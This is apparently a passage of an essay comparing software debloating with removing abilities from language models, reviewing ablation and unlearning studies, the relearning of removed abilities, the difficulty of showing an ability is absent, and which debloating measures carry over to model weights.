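Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested whether different abilities rely on different neurons. They gave six open models, with 24 billion to 123 billion weights, 46 tasks in four domains. Each problem was paired with a nearly identical one that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. By comparing a model's activity on the two problems, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most for each task. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the paired problem and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks. Setting the activations to zero instead had similar effects.

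| Domain of the disabled neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average | 25.9% | 2.5% |

A broad domain is therefore fairly separate from the others, but the tasks within it are not separate from each other. The middle column leaves out the task used to choose the neurons, so it shows the damage to related tasks. Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic and predicting what short programs will output. An operator who wanted to remove only one of these tasks would count much of the 32% as unwanted damage. Moonshot faced a similar problem when it tried to limit hacking without harming general coding.

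*SCALPEL* (2026) reports an attempt to remove 24 abilities, one at a time, from a Llama model with one billion weights by slightly adjusting those weights. When the target was translation, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 57.5%, while the model's overall capability score rose slightly, from 0.497 to 0.513. The edit was selective, but the model still translated correctly more than half the time. When the target was language generation, accuracy fell from 100% to 77.8%, the overall score fell to 0.415, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

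These edits made an ability less reliable, whereas a deleted instruction never runs again. A program that reaches a deleted function often stops with an error, which alerts the user, but a model may keep answering after losing part of an ability. When Shilov, Fel and colleagues asked for the missing factor in 799 = 17 × ?, the intact model gave 47 with near certainty. With the multiplication group switched off, its most likely answer was 43, which is wrong.

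Abilities can also depend on each other even when they share few weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that set the most important weights for each of several abilities to zero. Any two abilities' sets had less than 3.3% of their combined weights in common, yet removing one set could still impair other abilities. One ability, which the paper calls detection, could not be removed from a Llama model without wrecking the model. A debloater can often find the dependencies between a program's functions by tracing their calls, but weights contain no list of calls to trace.

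The comparison between model weights and program code mostly fails for exact deletion. Someone can set a chosen weight to zero as precisely as a debloater deletes an instruction, but cannot limit the effect to one ability with the same precision.

### Return and absence

Removing an ability from a model is also less permanent than deleting a function from a program. To restore a deleted function, a programmer needs a copy of it or has to know how to write it, but a model can relearn an ability from examples alone, often quickly after unlearning. Han and colleagues did not retrain their models, so their results do not show whether other neurons could take over from the disabled ones.

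Showing that an ability is absent is harder still. Brown and Pande's analyser lists a program's gadgets by fixed rules, without running the program. Nobody can list a model's abilities by reading its weights this way. testingthewaters quotes Elhage and colleagues' observation that people "routinely discover model capabilities" even years after a large model is trained. If a model fails a test, the ability may be gone, or the tester may just have used the wrong prompt.

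The search by Shilov, Fel and colleagues is the closest of these methods to a gadget scan, because it did not require naming the behaviours in advance. But groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of even a single layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The researchers say that failing to find a group does not prove that none exists. The prompts may include too few relevant examples, the influence scores may miss the right neurons, or the sorting step may separate neurons that work together. The search also examined only the last position in each prompt, so it would miss mechanisms that work across several words.

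Researchers may be a long way from breaking a model down fully into understandable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus away from this goal and towards work that can help with safety sooner, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour.

### Which debloating measures carry over

Some measures of debloating have a reasonable counterpart for weights.

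| Measure for programs | Nearest counterpart for weights | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gadgets removed | Number of neurons or weights removed | Easy to count, but uninformative |
| Expressivity | Scores on tests of many abilities | Only for abilities that someone tests |
| Gadget quality (difficulty of use) | Amount of further training needed to restore the ability | Yes |
| Comparison of outputs, as in DIFFER | Running the original and edited models on the same prompts | Yes |
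| False removal | Loss of accuracy on abilities to keep | Yes, if the tests are sensitive enough |
| False retention | Speed of relearning, compared with a model that never saw the material | Yes, but the comparison model is expensive |
| Special-purpose gadgets | None | No |
| Gadget locality | None | No |

Counting deleted neurons is at least as misleading as counting gadgets. According to *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), switching off a small set of "keystone" neurons made a model fail completely on four benchmarks. With neurons chosen at random, it took nearly 10% of all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do the same. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that in models specialised for one task, removing about 10% of neurons destroyed accuracy if they were the ones most specific to that task, while removing neurons associated with other material reduced accuracy only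 gradually, even at 35%.

Tests of what a model has kept can also miss small losses. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes switching off 5 to 40 of the 131,072 neurons in a small Llama model to reduce demographic bias. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, and the paper attributes a slight rise in one of them to chance. Broad benchmarks like these would probably not reveal the loss of a single narrow skill.

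The difficulty of restoring an ability is a better measure because it reflects how much work an attacker must do. It corresponds to gadget quality, and researchers can measure it in training steps or tokens of text. But it depends on the training method, so a more efficient method may later restore the same ability with less training.

Special-purpose gadgets have no counterpart in model weights because weights cannot make system calls. The harness makes them, so the system calls an agent can trigger depend on its tools and credentials. Locality has no useful counterpart either, because a prompt, unlike a typical code-reuse exploit, contains no memory addresses. The same prompt may therefore work on any model that still has the ability it relies on, wherever in the weights that ability lies.
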